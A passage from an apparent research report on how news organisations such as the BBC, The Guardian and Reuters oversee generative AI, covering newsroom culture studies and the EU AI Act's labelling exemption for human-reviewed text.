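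Jalalian Ebrahimi writes in his abstract that the BBC's tools cut manual rewriting from 30 minutes to under five. In their article, he and Bucy write only that a rewrite "can take about 30 minutes" and that the BBC designed Style Assist to shorten that substantially. NewscastStudio reported that the BBC's announcement was about publishing more local stories without extending production time, and that the BBC still had to measure the benefits. The 30 minutes is therefore a rough estimate, and the five minutes looks more like a target than a result.

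Five minutes would be a tight target if it included the check. Reading a 500-word story and its AI version once each takes just over four minutes at 240 words a minute, which leaves less than a minute for corrections. If the five minutes covers only the rewriting, the total with the check is nearer ten. Either would save a lot of time, but the BBC would have to say which it means.

The BBC tells readers more about its use of AI than Reuters does. It promised to disclose any AI assistance in the trials, not only when AI played a defining role. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi report that a hexagon icon with the words "How we used AI" now appears at the top of such content.

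But the BBC also uses AI for speed and volume. In another pilot, AI transcribed radio commentary on football and identified goals and red cards, and journalists checked the text before it appeared live on the BBC Sport app, according to the broadcasting trade site IBC. In an interview published by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025), a BBC speaker hoped to provide a live text page for every match the corporation covers on radio. On a Saturday afternoon with many matches, the journalists checking those pages would have a deadline similar to the one at Reuters.

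### A Responsible AI team that relies on culture

James Fletcher leads work on responsible AI across the whole BBC, including news. His team has one group for governance and risk, one for principles and policy, and one for evaluation and data science. A separate unit, Editorial Policy, is responsible for the editorial rules, and Fletcher's team has to make sure AI doesn't undermine them.

He told the Reuters Institute that his team thinks about doing this "through culture as much as through compliance". He models this on how BBC staff already handle editorial risk. Thousands of people make risky decisions every day, mostly well and on their own, and turn to a central team when they need support. A central team could never approve all those decisions, and written rules alone probably achieve little because newsrooms seldom have a way to enforce them.

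The comparison is imperfect because AI errors can be harder to recognise than libel. A producer who is about to accuse someone of fraud knows to call a lawyer because she has learned what libel looks like, but nothing in a fluent paragraph alerts her to an invented quotation. Staff can only ask for help with problems they notice, so the culture Fletcher wants depends heavily on his evaluation group finding out where each tool tends to fail and telling its users. Some faults, such as a translation tool's tendency to use male pronouns, appear only when someone examines thousands of texts together.

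Fletcher was describing his own team's aims, and culture is hard to measure. One measure of success would be how many journalists report an AI error before anyone outside the BBC complains.

### The Guardian no longer rejects generative AI

Jalalian Ebrahimi writes in an abstract that The Guardian rejects generative tools to protect its editorial autonomy. This overstates even the newspaper's old rule. MediaPost's *'The Guardian' Updates Its Editorial Code* quotes an earlier version of the code, under which AI should not generate text or images for direct insertion into published journalism "outside of exceptional and specific circumstances". A senior editor had to approve the exceptions. The rule restricted what the newspaper could publish but left room for AI in research.

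The description is now out of date too, as Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi acknowledge. Under The Guardian's *Editorial code of practice and guidance* (2026), amended in March 2026, journalists may use AI tools "carefully and responsibly, as part of the creation of journalism". The code still warns that generative AI introduces errors unpredictably. Readers are also still entitled to expect that the person in the byline wrote the work, a standard that Cleveland.com's rewrite desk would not meet.

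A Guardian reporter who wants AI to compare a hundred speeches by members of parliament must first decide whether this is a "significant use". If it is, she needs explicit approval from a senior duty editor, which in Britain means the editor-in-chief or one of four other senior editors. She remains accountable for the article, and the newspaper must tell readers clearly about the use of AI.

The code requires approval "in advance" for digitally altered images but doesn't specify when the editor has to approve the use of AI, so an editor might first hear of it when the article is finished. The word "significant" leaves a bigger gap, because reporters decide for themselves what counts as significant. The New York Times's bureau chief, who asked a tool for Pierre Poilievre's latest remarks, might well have considered that an ordinary search.

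The Guardian's training should help with this. *The Guardian updates its AI policies around training, trust and in-house tools* reports that all staff must now take a course on how AI works and how to use it responsibly. Chris Moran of The Guardian told an Oxford conference that it teaches journalists to be sceptical of whatever the models produce, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026).

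Moran also presented an internal chatbot for searching the archive and a tool that summarises politicians' speeches. On 17 March, the day he spoke, The Guardian launched topic pages on which AI groups articles into storylines and writes a very short title for each. Readers see these AI-written titles, which carry less risk than an article, though a four-word title can still misdescribe a court case.

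The Guardian has not built a public chatbot. Moran doubts that an answer counts as Guardian journalism just because a model searched the newspaper's archive, since nobody commissioned or edited the answer. Politico's managers made nearly the opposite argument when they placed the Report-Builder "outside the newsroom" but still published its reports under Politico's name.

### Does purpose explain the differences?

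The Guardian's purpose does not easily explain why it changed its rule in March 2026. A trust has owned the newspaper since 1936, and its purpose did not change when the rule did. Moran gives a practical reason. He realised that the most important AI tools were the ones any journalist could open in a browser, so the newspaper turned to training. Purpose may still explain why The Guardian kept the requirement for a senior editor's approval when it relaxed the rest of the rule.

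Another problem is that news agencies disagree. PA Media, a British agency, also sells fast news to other companies, but its editor-in-chief, Jack Lefley, calls AI-generated content on its newswire "a red line". Asked at the March conference whether PA would let AI skim a set of press releases and write a summary, he said no. Galloni said Reuters does. According to Tobitt, she explained that much of Reuters' news goes to financial customers and comes from company results and central bank statements. PA's customers are publishers and broadcasters, who rely on it for reporters in courtrooms and parliament. Whether an agency uses AI-written headlines therefore depends on its customers and the kind of document, as well as its commercial purpose.

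The kind of task also explains a good deal within each organisation:

| Task | Reuters | BBC | The Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condensing finished articles | Bullet points on most major stories | At a Glance bullet points on selected stories | Short storyline titles on topic pages |
| Reworking other material for publication | Headlines and first paragraphs from press releases | Local reporters' stories in BBC style | Not a routine use |
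| Searching or transcribing | 20,000 pages of photographed Syrian documents | Football commentary | Interviews, parliamentary documents and its own archive |

*Uses that the organisations, their staff or Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi described in 2025 and 2026.*

All three use AI to search and condense material, where a journalist has the source at hand and can check the output against it. In the first row, Reuters and the BBC work in almost the same way, although Reuters has a market logic and the BBC a public one. At both, the model shortens a finished article and a journalist edits the result. The organisations differ most in the second row, where Reuters has customers who pay to get news seconds earlier.

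Money may matter too. Galloni said Thomson Reuters spends $200 million a year building AI tools. Few publishers could afford that, or a BBC-style team for responsible AI. In a survey of 448 newsrooms cited by the Reuters Institute, 57% had no AI representation in their organisation. Arafat and Cooper studied Egyptian newsrooms in *Examining News Innovation Narratives, Practices and Institutional Logics* (2025) because researchers had concentrated on big Western media. The three organisations in this section are all wealthy and English-language, so they can't show how a newsroom with the BBC's ideals and a tiny budget would use AI.

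These three cases also don't show whether purpose or funding shapes an organisation's use of AI. Traders pay Reuters for speed, the public pays the BBC for reliability, and many of The Guardian's readers contribute because they value its writers. Each organisation may be following its own purpose, or all three may be giving the people who pay what they want. Both explanations predict the same behaviour here, but they would predict different behaviour if an organisation's income changed while its purpose stayed the same. A researcher could look for such cases.

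A public-service purpose can both encourage and limit the use of AI. *The logics of innovation* (2025), a study of innovation laboratories at public broadcasters, describes an environment that both demands innovation and constrains it. The BBC fits that description, since it reviews local stories carefully but also wants to cover every football match. Companies with the same owner can also differ sharply. Axel Springer owns both Politico and Business Insider, but only one of them put editors in charge of its AI stories.

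The study also relies on evidence that was likely to support its conclusion. Organisations write AI policies partly to tell the public what they stand for, so a researcher who reads the policies will find many statements of purpose. Organisations may act differently under pressure. In December 2024, nearly 500 journalists at The Guardian and its sister paper, The Observer, went on strike over The Observer's proposed sale. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi report that managers allegedly used ChatGPT and Claude during the strike to suggest headlines and describe photographs. The journalists' union called this an attempt to undermine collective bargaining. The managers dispute the details, but if the allegation is true, The Guardian turned to generative AI because it was short of staff, while its stricter code was still in force.

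## Dutch, Chinese, French and American newsrooms: how professional culture shapes the use of tools

Journalists bring their own values and habits to a tool, whatever their employer wants it for. They learn from training and colleagues what counts as good work, who may overrule them and how far to rely on technical staff. Researchers call this professional culture. If this culture matters for oversight, journalists in different places should use the same kind of tool differently even when their tasks, budgets and laws are similar. The clearest comparison between places is of how journalists use software that counts clicks, and it predates generative AI.

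### The same click counter in New York and Paris

Angèle Christin, who studies communication at Stanford University, spent several years shadowing web journalists in the United States and France. *When it comes to chasing clicks, journalists say one thing* (Christin, 2014) draws on more than 400 hours of observation at six publications and about 100 interviews, which let her compare what journalists said with what they did. Many writers told her they didn't care about page views, but they almost always checked whether they were among the ten most-read.

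*Counting Clicks* (Christin, 2018) compared one site in New York with one in Paris. According to the Sydney Review of Books, both used Chartbeat, a program that tracks an article's readers in real time. The writers in Paris cared much more about traffic, although the French state subsidises the news media heavily. According to Stanford News' *What this Stanford scholar learned about clickbait will surprise you* (2018), the French writers saw clicks as a sign of their influence on public debate. The Americans treated them as a technical game, separate from their identity as journalists, and left the commercial worries to their editors.

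An article from LSE (2021) explains that the two sites also divided authority differently. The New York site had clear roles, central authority and known rules. In Paris the hierarchy was looser, and each journalist had to work out what counted as good performance. Journalists are probably more tempted to watch a public score when they get no other feedback on their work.

Christin's comparison suggests how a rule requiring human review of AI might work differently in the two newsrooms, although she did not study AI. At the New York site, everyone would know which editor had to approve an AI draft, and reporters might check it less carefully because they knew he would check it too. At the Paris site, writers would probably monitor their own use of AI. Some would do it very well, but an error could get through because no one was specifically responsible for catching it.

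Because the comparison covers only one site per country, it can't show that the difference is national. *The Traffic Factories* (Petre, 2015) found that audience numbers affected two American organisations, The New York Times and the blog publisher Gawker Media, very differently. Christin lists a site's size, age, finances, management style and the age of its staff as factors alongside its country. She also found the most conflicted attitudes to clicks at ambitious publications with unstable finances, so finances still matter even though they didn't predict which writers cared more about clicks.

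### Two pictures of Dutch newsrooms

For *On Controlled Change*, Tomás Dodds and three colleagues interviewed 13 people at Dutch news organisations between May and August 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. They conclude that journalists were keeping their authority by deciding how AI entered the newsroom. The title comes from an editor-in-chief who expected "a controlled change" and said of his newsroom's priorities, "Fast is second."

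The interviewees described three ways of keeping control. They wrote guidelines that they expected to revise within months. They tested tools before relying on them. In one newsroom, journalists sent the IT department a list of what they wished AI could do and wrote prompts together in small groups. They also discussed what AI should not do. One technology journalist objected to having a model summarise a 30-page document, because he was paid to read documents critically. Another journalist was happy to give a tool some links and get a quick recap of the night's events in Ukraine. Both distinguished routine work from journalism, but they differed on which tasks were routine.

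These interviews are good evidence of what Dutch journalists wanted to do, but weaker evidence that they succeeded, because nobody watched them work. The writers Christin studied show that what journalists say they do can be far from what they do. Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor of the Dutch newspaper NRC, published AI-generated quotations after warning colleagues about them.

A second study, *Knowledge Silos as a Barrier to Responsible AI Practices in Journalism* (Dodds, Vandendaele and colleagues, 2025), gives a less orderly picture, based on interviews with 14 people at de Telegraaf, de Volkskrant and the broadcasters NOS and RTL. A knowledge silo is a group that knows something its colleagues need and doesn't pass it on. An editor at de Telegraaf could not explain the newsroom's language tools and referred the researchers to an IT technician. An RTL editor admitted that he sat in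 his office thinking about what staff should do about AI while his journalists already understood the tools better than he did. A journalist at de Volkskrant believed that the parent company, DPG, was busy with AI but that her own newsroom was not.

De Volkskrant, NOS and RTL appear in both studies, and Dodds led both, so the contrast is unlikely to come from having different research teams. The researchers probably heard from people in different positions. The first study included strategy directors and innovation managers, whose job is to know about the guidelines. In the second, a technology journalist at de Volkskrant said there was no solid conversation about guidelines at all. Both accounts could be true of one newsroom if the people who discuss the rules rarely talk to the people who have to follow them.

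Silos weaken the human check because checking takes several kinds of knowledge. Suppose a supplier replaces the model behind a summarising tool, and the new model often leaves out the name of the person making a claim. The technician knows that the model has changed, the reporter knows who made the claim, and the editor decides how much checking a summary needs. If they don't talk, the reporter keeps looking for the old model's mistakes.

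De Telegraaf dealt with this by having editors and product staff watch suppliers' demonstrations together before choosing a tool. One editor there said that a tool for cutting a 700-word web article to 500 words for print should pass a journalistic test as well as a technical one. Someone has to read the shortened article, as well as check its length, to find out whether the tool cut anything important.

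Dodds and colleagues call their study exploratory. They recruited people who already used AI, so they may have missed the newsrooms' least informed staff. Later work supports their findings on relations with technicians but complicates the cultural explanation. For *Lost in translation*, de Cooker, Arets and colleagues (2025) interviewed investigative journalists at 25 Dutch news organisations. They found that the journalists had trouble communicating with IT professionals, but also had too little time, staff and technical guidance. Silos may have less to do with culture than with both departments being too busy to meet.

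### In China, a reviewer also checks for political risk

The people interviewed for *It Might be Technically Impressive, But It's Practically Useless to us* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) work under a different kind of pressure. They were 17 journalists, six AI technologists and three data annotators (who label examples for training AI models) at five leading Chinese news organisations. Nine of them also took part in three workshops.

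The Chinese government expects news organisations to innovate, and one senior manager said hers often showed off its AI during official inspections. But she also said even a small error could be catastrophic. She compared her newsroom to a ship in a storm that would sink if it stood still and might break up if it went too fast.

This affects what reviewers look for. The Chinese journalists check for factual errors, as reviewers do elsewhere. But one said they were responsible to "the Party and the state" as well as to readers, that every piece had to align with their values, and that they therefore could not trust AI without rigorous oversight. Like an editor at Bergens Tidende, a Chinese editor checks whether a summary matches the story, but must also consider whether the authorities will object to it.

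The two questions can have opposite answers. Suppose a model accurately summarises a flood report, including a line about late warnings that embarrasses local officials. A reviewer who checks for accuracy keeps the line, while one who checks for political risk may delete it. If the line is deleted, more human oversight has given readers less accurate news. In Sorrentino and colleagues' terms, the editor may know what is true and still lack the right to publish it. Xiao and colleagues did not compare AI drafts with published articles, so they can't say how often reviewers make such deletions.

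One manager said that editing AI text felt like editing a junior reporter's work. The comparison is a useful guide to how much attention AI text needs, but an editor can ask a junior reporter where a claim came from, while a language model's answer to that question may name a source that doesn't exist.

In the Chinese newsrooms, journalists had more power than technologists, unlike at The Washington Post, where a product team launched podcasts that had failed the newsroom's own test. Technologists said they joined projects after the main decisions had been made, and one kept better ideas to himself because of "an unspoken rule that journalists know best". The resulting tools still disappointed the journalists. One journalist had asked for a tool to "enhance news fairness" but could not tell the technologist whether fairness meant equal representation or unbiased language. The technologists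 first learned in the workshops why journalists had found their tools useless.

Journalists who are put in charge therefore also have to tell technologists what a bad result looks like, which is easier with examples than with definitions. The journalist who wanted fairness could have marked ten unfair articles and explained what was wrong with each.

The annotators had even less influence, and said they had never taken part in specialised training or formal meetings. But an annotator who labels a reader's comment as hostile makes a small editorial judgement that the system may repeat thousands of times. If she misunderstands what the newsroom means by hostile, a journalist who sees only the final percentages is unlikely to notice.

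### What German local reporters would hand over

Few local newspapers have technologists. For *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can*, Cifliku and Heuer (2026) interviewed 21 local journalists in western Germany in the summer of 2025. They asked each journalist how they would investigate crime in their area using hundreds of police press releases, then showed them videos of two prototype tools that could collect the releases and draw a map. One tool repeats steps that the user demonstrates on a web page, and the other follows typed instructions.

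The journalists wanted to hand over work they considered clerical, such as rewording press releases, laying out pages, compiling newsletters and watching websites for possible stories. One said of rewording releases and looking for pictures, "that is not really journalism!" They wanted to keep interviews, investigations and relationships with local people.

Six said that their subjects changed too often for automation to help much. Suppose a reporter spends two hours setting up and testing a tool that saves her 20 minutes per use, less five minutes to check the result. She gains 15 minutes each time and recovers the two hours after eight uses. That takes about two months for a weekly crime roundup, but it never happens for a one-off story, such as a council vote to close a swimming pool. A general chatbot needs much less setting up, but she won't know its usual mistakes on a new subject,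 so the check should take longer.

Two of the journalists found it helpful to see an AI's reasoning, but another said he would trust the machine without seeing the individual steps, as he trusts a laptop without knowing how it works. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people given explanations missed more errors than people given the source text, so more explanation is not necessarily better.

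Several interviewees were more worried about what numbers mean. One pointed out that people treat a figure as concrete when its meaning may not be. The crime map, for example, would show the incidents that the police chose to announce, which may be quite different from the crimes people committed. A caption saying "each dot is one police press release" would make this clear, but a long account of how the model sorted the releases would not. For local reporters, the most useful explanation may be a plain statement of where each number came from and what it leaves out.

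Some of these journalists said they would not attempt the crime analysis themselves, and a person who can't do an analysis will struggle to check one. But she can check a sample of the tool's classifications against the original releases, which takes no statistical training and perhaps an hour. If the tool misclassifies one release in ten and she reads 20 chosen at random, she has an 88% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.9²⁰).

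All the participants saw advantages in the tools, but they had watched scripted videos and used neither prototype. Their answers show what they hope to delegate, but can't show whether the tools would save them time. Several feared that checking AI output would double their work.

### Giving journalists a say in the tool

In participatory design, the people who will use a tool help decide what it does. A council reporter might ask for a transcription tool that shows the minute and second of the recording with every quotation. The technologist would explain the trade-offs, and they would try it on a real meeting. The editors of Fjell-Ljom did something similar when they saw their model produce fabricated quotations and added a step to check for them.

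*Incorporation of Journalistic Approaches Into Algorithm Design* (Bastian, Trilling and Makhortykh, 2026) argues that developers should build journalistic values into tools from the start, and that individual journalists have little influence unless their employer sets up a way for them to give feedback. A newsroom can write its priorities into the formula of a program that ranks articles. It can't do that inside a language model it has bought, but it can choose the sources, the instructions, the automatic checks and the point at which a person must approve the result.

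*Gradual Voluntary Participation* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), by the same researchers who divided editorial authority into three parts, proposes a way to organise such participation. It draws on interviews with ten people at one independent local newsroom in continental Europe. Most had little interest in designing screens but wanted a say in the rules, including what a journalist must not do with AI and what happens when something goes wrong. Eight attached conditions to taking part. One said that it was extra work and should count as working time.

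The framework places each form of participation on a grid. One axis is depth, from helping to define policy, through shaping work processes and designing tools together, to building the underlying systems. The other is scope, from a single newsroom to groups of newsrooms, the whole industry and the public. A reporter could help design her paper's transcription tool and ignore national AI standards, while a colleague could do the reverse. Older models arrange participation as a ladder, so they would have to rank one of the two above the other.

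Five principles are meant to make participation worthwhile. Newsrooms should recognise participation without forcing anyone to take part, review their values regularly, offer training when people need it, let journalists override the AI, and record who decided what. Training offered when needed would have suited an interviewee who had taken a general AI course and come away without any guidelines for journalism.

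Consultation can be token. A manager might sign a three-year contract for a tool and only then invite reporters to comment on its menus. The reporters would spend time on this, and the company could say that staff had helped to design the tool, although managers had already made the important decision. Sorrentino and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Their framework has no means of enforcement, and they illustrate it only with a hypothetical newsroom. *Responsible AI in Media Organizations*, which followed four attempts to use ethical tools at three Dutch media organisations, also found that making such tools available was not enough and that they needed awareness and support within the organisation.

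Another weakness of voluntary participation is that enthusiasts are more likely to volunteer than reluctant colleagues, who may have to check the output anyway. At McClatchy, a group of volunteers might have designed a very good rewriting tool without hearing from the reporters who refused to put their names on the stories it produced.

A newsroom can check whether participation is real by asking which decision it changed. It could also give the participating staff a decision that managers can't overrule, such as whether a tool may leave its trial period. Politico's union won that sort of influence through a contract and an arbitrator. Participatory design is friendlier and could start earlier, before anyone has built the tool, but a company that ignores its staff's advice faces no penalty unless another rule imposes one.

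### Culture, money, law or task?

It is tempting to put these studies side by side and conclude that the Dutch are cautious, the Chinese fearful and the Germans practical. But the newsrooms differ in much more than culture:

| Study | What journalists did or said | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Christin | Writers in Paris cared more about clicks than writers in New York | Differences between two particular sites |
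| *On Controlled Change* | Dutch journalists limited and tested AI | The tools were new and made many mistakes |
| Xiao and colleagues | Chinese journalists checked for political risk as well as accuracy | Law and state control |
| Cifliku and Heuer | German local journalists wanted to delegate routine work | Small staffs and the kind of work they do |

Law is the strongest alternative to culture as an explanation for how Chinese journalists check AI tools. Xiao and colleagues note that since 2020 the country has treated making misleading content with AI as a crime. A Chinese editor who checks every line to avoid punishment may have much the same professional values as a Norwegian editor. Researchers can't easily learn from interviews what she would do without the threat, and she may not know herself.

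Newsrooms within one country also disagree about how many errors to tolerate, and national culture can't explain those differences. *The GenAI Catch-22* covers four Norwegian newsrooms, all of which required a person to approve AI-generated content. In January 2025 the AI manager at the newspaper Dagbladet said that some mistakes would happen while people experimented, and VG's manager also wanted more tolerance of errors. The manager at the broadcaster TV2 was stricter, saying in October that two or three errors in every story would not be acceptable. Timing may explain part of the difference between Dagbladet and TV2, since people forgive a new tool more readily.

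Interviews can still show how something happens. The case of the Chinese technologist who kept quiet because journalists "know best" shows how a newsroom can end up with a tool that nobody wanted, which a satisfaction survey would not. A single well-observed comparison can also disprove a general claim, and Christin's work is strong evidence against the idea that software has the same effect wherever people install it. Showing that national culture caused the difference would require studying several newsrooms in each country.

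When researchers compare only a few newsrooms per country, chance alone can make one country look better at catching AI errors. Suppose they rank newsrooms from two countries by how many errors their journalists catch, and nationality makes no difference. With one newsroom per country, one country will still come out ahead, barring a tie. With two per country, both newsrooms from one country will outrank both from the other a third of the time. With four per country, such a clean split would happen only about 3% of the time (2 in 70).

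A publisher with newspapers in several countries could run this test. Mediahuis, for example, owns de Telegraaf and has an Irish business. Journalists at four titles in each of two countries would get the same tool and deadline, along with equivalent drafts containing planted errors, and the software would record what they changed. The researchers would choose newsrooms of similar size and avoid subjects such as court cases, where the law differs most. Afterwards, the researchers could show the journalists the errors they missed and ask who they had thought was responsible for finding them.

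## The European Union's labelling rule and its exemption for edited text

Chinese editors check AI text closely partly because the law can punish them for a mistake. The European Union gives publishers a milder incentive to check. Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, a publisher must tell readers when AI has written or altered a text on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

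The article defines neither review nor editorial control. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the fullest explanation of both terms. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, but the Commission wrote them for the national authorities that will enforce the law.

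### Who has to label what

The duty falls on the "deployer", the organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that when a reporter uses AI on her employer's instructions, the newspaper is the deployer. It is less clear who the deployer is when she secretly uses a chatbot that her newspaper has banned. A publisher outside the EU must also comply if it foresees that people in the EU will read the text.

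The rule applies only to text that is published, meant to inform the public, and about a matter of public interest. Text behind a paywall still counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it. Public interest covers politics, public services, health, the environment and most other subjects of public debate. One of the Commission's examples, which resembles the swimming-pool story, is an AI summary on a newspaper's website of an article about a town council's decision. The summary needs a label unless somebody reviews it, even though a journalist wrote the article.

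A news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user doesn't count as published. That would probably exclude a tool like Politico's Report-Builder, which wrote a separate report for each subscriber. The labelling rule for text therefore seems to miss the kind of product that editors are least able to check. (Under another part of Article 50, suppliers of chatbots must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.)

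### The conditions for leaving out the label

A publisher that wants the exemption needs either human review or editorial control. The European Commission takes human review to mean that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checks the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses it in practice.

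A spelling check, an editorial policy by itself or "cursory editorial approval" is not enough to qualify for the exemption. Automated review doesn't count either, so a second language model like VG's could support a journalist's check but not replace it, however few errors it missed.

This is much more specific than the phrase "human oversight" in Politico's union contract. But the Commission doesn't specify how thorough the fact-checking must be. An editor might have to compare every figure in the swimming-pool story with the council's budget, or only the ones that look odd. The Commission also lets media companies rely on their existing editorial processes. If a newspaper's process is for an editor to read each article once, a regulator could consider that cursory even if the publisher calls it its professional standard.

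The publisher must also show that a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission wants readers to be able to easily find the name and contact details of whoever holds it. Most newspapers already print these, so for them the exemption depends mainly on the review.

The order of human review and automated editing also matters. Suppose an editor approves the swimming-pool story and software then shortens it for the newspaper's app. If the software changes the substance, the short version needs either a new review or a label. The same would apply to the new versions that McClatchy's tool makes from published stories. If a tool only corrected a comma, the exemption would presumably still apply.

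### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the AI Act, came into force six days earlier and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. It did not postpone Article 50(4), as the law firm COBALT points out.

It did give some suppliers of generative AI four more months, until 2 December, to meet a separate duty to put marks in their systems' output that software can detect. The extra time was for systems already on the market before August. Newspapers that use such systems got no extra time to label their articles. They don't have to label anything they published before 2 August, but they must label an unreviewed AI text that they generated in July and published in August.

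### A code that requires no record of each review

Publishers can find more practical advice in the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drew up. The Commission judged it adequate on 8 July, and a board of member states' representatives endorsed that view the next day, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July.

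Codes like this one don't grant a presumption of conformity, according to the preamble to the Omnibus (Council of the EU, 2026), so the trade site PPC Land (2026) goes too far when it describes signing as a way to obtain "a presumption of compliance". Signatories do get simpler supervision, because authorities will concentrate on whether they have followed the code. Other organisations may have to answer more questions about how they comply.

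Under the code, a media company already subject to editorial standards may use its existing procedures. Other signatories, such as a research centre with a blog, need a written policy that names the person responsible and describes the staff and procedures for review. Neither group has to document individual reviews.

There are good reasons not to require a log of every check. It would burden a small newsroom, and it could let a state authority examine how an editor handled a story about the government. The code also states that its rules on review must not affect media freedom or the protection of sources. But if someone complains about an article, the authority may have no way to find out whether anybody reviewed it.

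Some publishers may keep records anyway. Labrador CMS, which sells publishing software to newsrooms, offers to log journalists' edits to AI drafts as evidence for the exemption. The log would show that someone changed the draft, but not that they checked the facts. A reporter who compared every sentence with her notes and found no mistakes would leave no edits. A better log would record which sources the reviewer opened, though it still couldn't show whether she read them.

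### Four versions of the swimming-pool story

| How the newspaper handles the AI text | Does it need a label? | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| An editor rewrites an AI draft | No, if he also checks the facts | How many facts he must check |
| An editor approves a 400-word draft after a ten-second look | Yes | Whether a court would be as strict as the Commission |
| A live summary goes online unread | Yes | Whether the label can come off after a later review |
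| The reporter checks an AI summary of her own article | Probably not | Whether a check of a few seconds is enough |

*An interpretation of Article 50(4) and the Commission's guidelines, assuming that the newspaper holds editorial responsibility.*

The editor in the first row could lose the exemption despite doing the most work. If he improves every sentence but never asks whether the councillor said the words in the draft, he has not done the minimum the Commission expects. The students who made TikTok videos also rewrote about half their scripts and still missed errors.

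In ten seconds, an editor can read only about 40 words, a tenth of the draft in the second row. The answer might be different for a very short text, such as a ten-word alert, which a specialist at a news agency could read in that time and compare with a highlighted line in the press release. The Commission sets no minimum time, so a regulator would have to decide whether the specialist examined the substance.

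The live summary is the clearest case. Readers must see the label by the time they first see the text, so an editor who reads the summary after publication is too late for anyone who has already read it. The newspaper's legal responsibility for the summary isn't enough to exempt it, because the exemption also requires review or control.

The newspaper doesn't need a second reviewer for the summary in the last row, because the guidelines allow review by one person with relevant knowledge, and the reporter knows the story best. But at Bergens Tidende, where reporters check summaries this way, the check can take only a few seconds. An EU newspaper could have trouble defending such a quick check as a deliberate examination.

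### Different terms for pictures, sound and video

An editor's approval doesn't remove the duty to label a deepfake. The AI Act defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. If a newspaper illustrates the swimming-pool story with a realistic AI image of the councillor at the pool, it must label the image even if the editor-in-chief has checked it carefully. Artistic and satirical works also require disclosure, but in a lighter form.

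Under the code, audio without a screen should begin with a spoken notice. An AI copy of a real presenter's voice would need the notice even if it read an article a journalist had written and checked. It is less certain whether an invented AI host, like those in The Washington Post's podcasts, counts as a deepfake. The European Commission counts invented people who could plausibly exist, but the voice must also falsely appear authentic, which depends partly on what listeners expect.

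### Should edited text be treated alike, however it began?

Publishers can argue that edited text should be exempt from labelling. A newspaper that publishes a false quotation has to correct it whether a reporter, a news agency or a language model wrote the first draft. Readers don't normally learn which paragraphs began as a press release, and a label on a carefully checked article could make them distrust it for no good reason. It would also be hard to decide how much of a draft an editor must rewrite before the label can be removed.

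This argument is strong if the label is a warning about unreliable text, but the code's preamble describes it as information about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. Review can make an article more accurate without changing who or what wrote the draft. The exemption doesn't help readers who want to avoid AI-written news on principle, because even the best-checked AI article carries no label.

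Veronika Macurova Krizova of Czech Television, who took part in the working groups behind the code, told the Reuters Institute that she doubts how well the exemption will work in practice. A journalist who leaves the citations unopened, she said, can easily go further and "end up with an almost ready final piece". The Commission's definition addresses part of her objection, since a journalist who checks nothing doesn't qualify for the exemption. But an authority would still have to find out that the check was skipped, which it couldn't tell from the published text alone.

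Experiments suggest her worry is justified. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people who saw an AI's explanation instead of the source text missed more than half of the errors, even though checking was their only task. Journalists whose newspaper asks them to make an honest effort could still review text poorly.

### The incentive to look as if somebody checked

A publisher with an AI text can label it, review it properly, or review it only in name. Publishers have a reason to avoid the label because readers are uncomfortable with AI-made news. Proper review takes time, while a nominal review takes almost none and is likely to go unpunished if nobody complains.

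The maximum fine for breaking the rule is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. Suppose a small newspaper with a turnover of €5 million publishes 20 AI summaries every day. If it replaces a check of two and a half minutes on each summary with a ten-second look, it saves 47 minutes a day, or about 284 hours a year, worth about €11,400 at €40 an hour.

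The newspaper's maximum fine would be €150,000. On financial grounds alone, nominal review would save money as long as the yearly chance of that fine was below about 8% (11,400 ÷ 150,000). A smaller fine is more likely because authorities must keep fines proportionate, and nominal review would then save money even if the chance of a fine were higher. The calculation leaves out the cost of lawsuits and lost readers, which may be better reasons to check than the AI Act.

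The European Media Freedom Act, a separate EU law, gives news organisations extra protection when a very large platform wants to remove or restrict their content. To get it, they must declare that they don't publish AI content without human review or editorial control, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. A newspaper that published unreviewed AI text with a clear label would comply with the AI Act but could not honestly make this declaration. The risk of losing the protection gives newspapers another reason to have a review procedure, whether or not the reviews are any good.

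Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority, which can also investigate on its own initiative. But readers are unlikely to complain about a missing label if they have no sign that AI wrote the text. The marks that AI suppliers must now add could help authorities, researchers and other journalists find such articles. However, the code doesn't require a hidden watermark in texts of under 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models work with), or roughly 150 English words, so a 60-word summary doesn't need one. A watermark in a longer article might show that AI wrote it, but not whether anybody checked it.

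Four months is too short to show how strictly national authorities will apply the rule. They could learn more by checking a publisher's texts than by reading its written procedure. An authority, or a press council if publishers preferred one, could take 50 unlabelled texts that a newspaper had made with AI and compare them with their sources. If ten contained errors that a basic fact-check would have caught, the newspaper would have trouble arguing that its reviews met the Commission's minimum.

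## When editors cannot check every item: Scroll and JP/Politiken

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a person has to examine the substance of each AI text, and an editor can do that for only so many texts a day. Suppose one editor checks 400-word AI drafts like the swimming-pool story, and that:

- she has three hours a day for this work;
- she reads 240 words a minute, so reading a draft takes 100 seconds;
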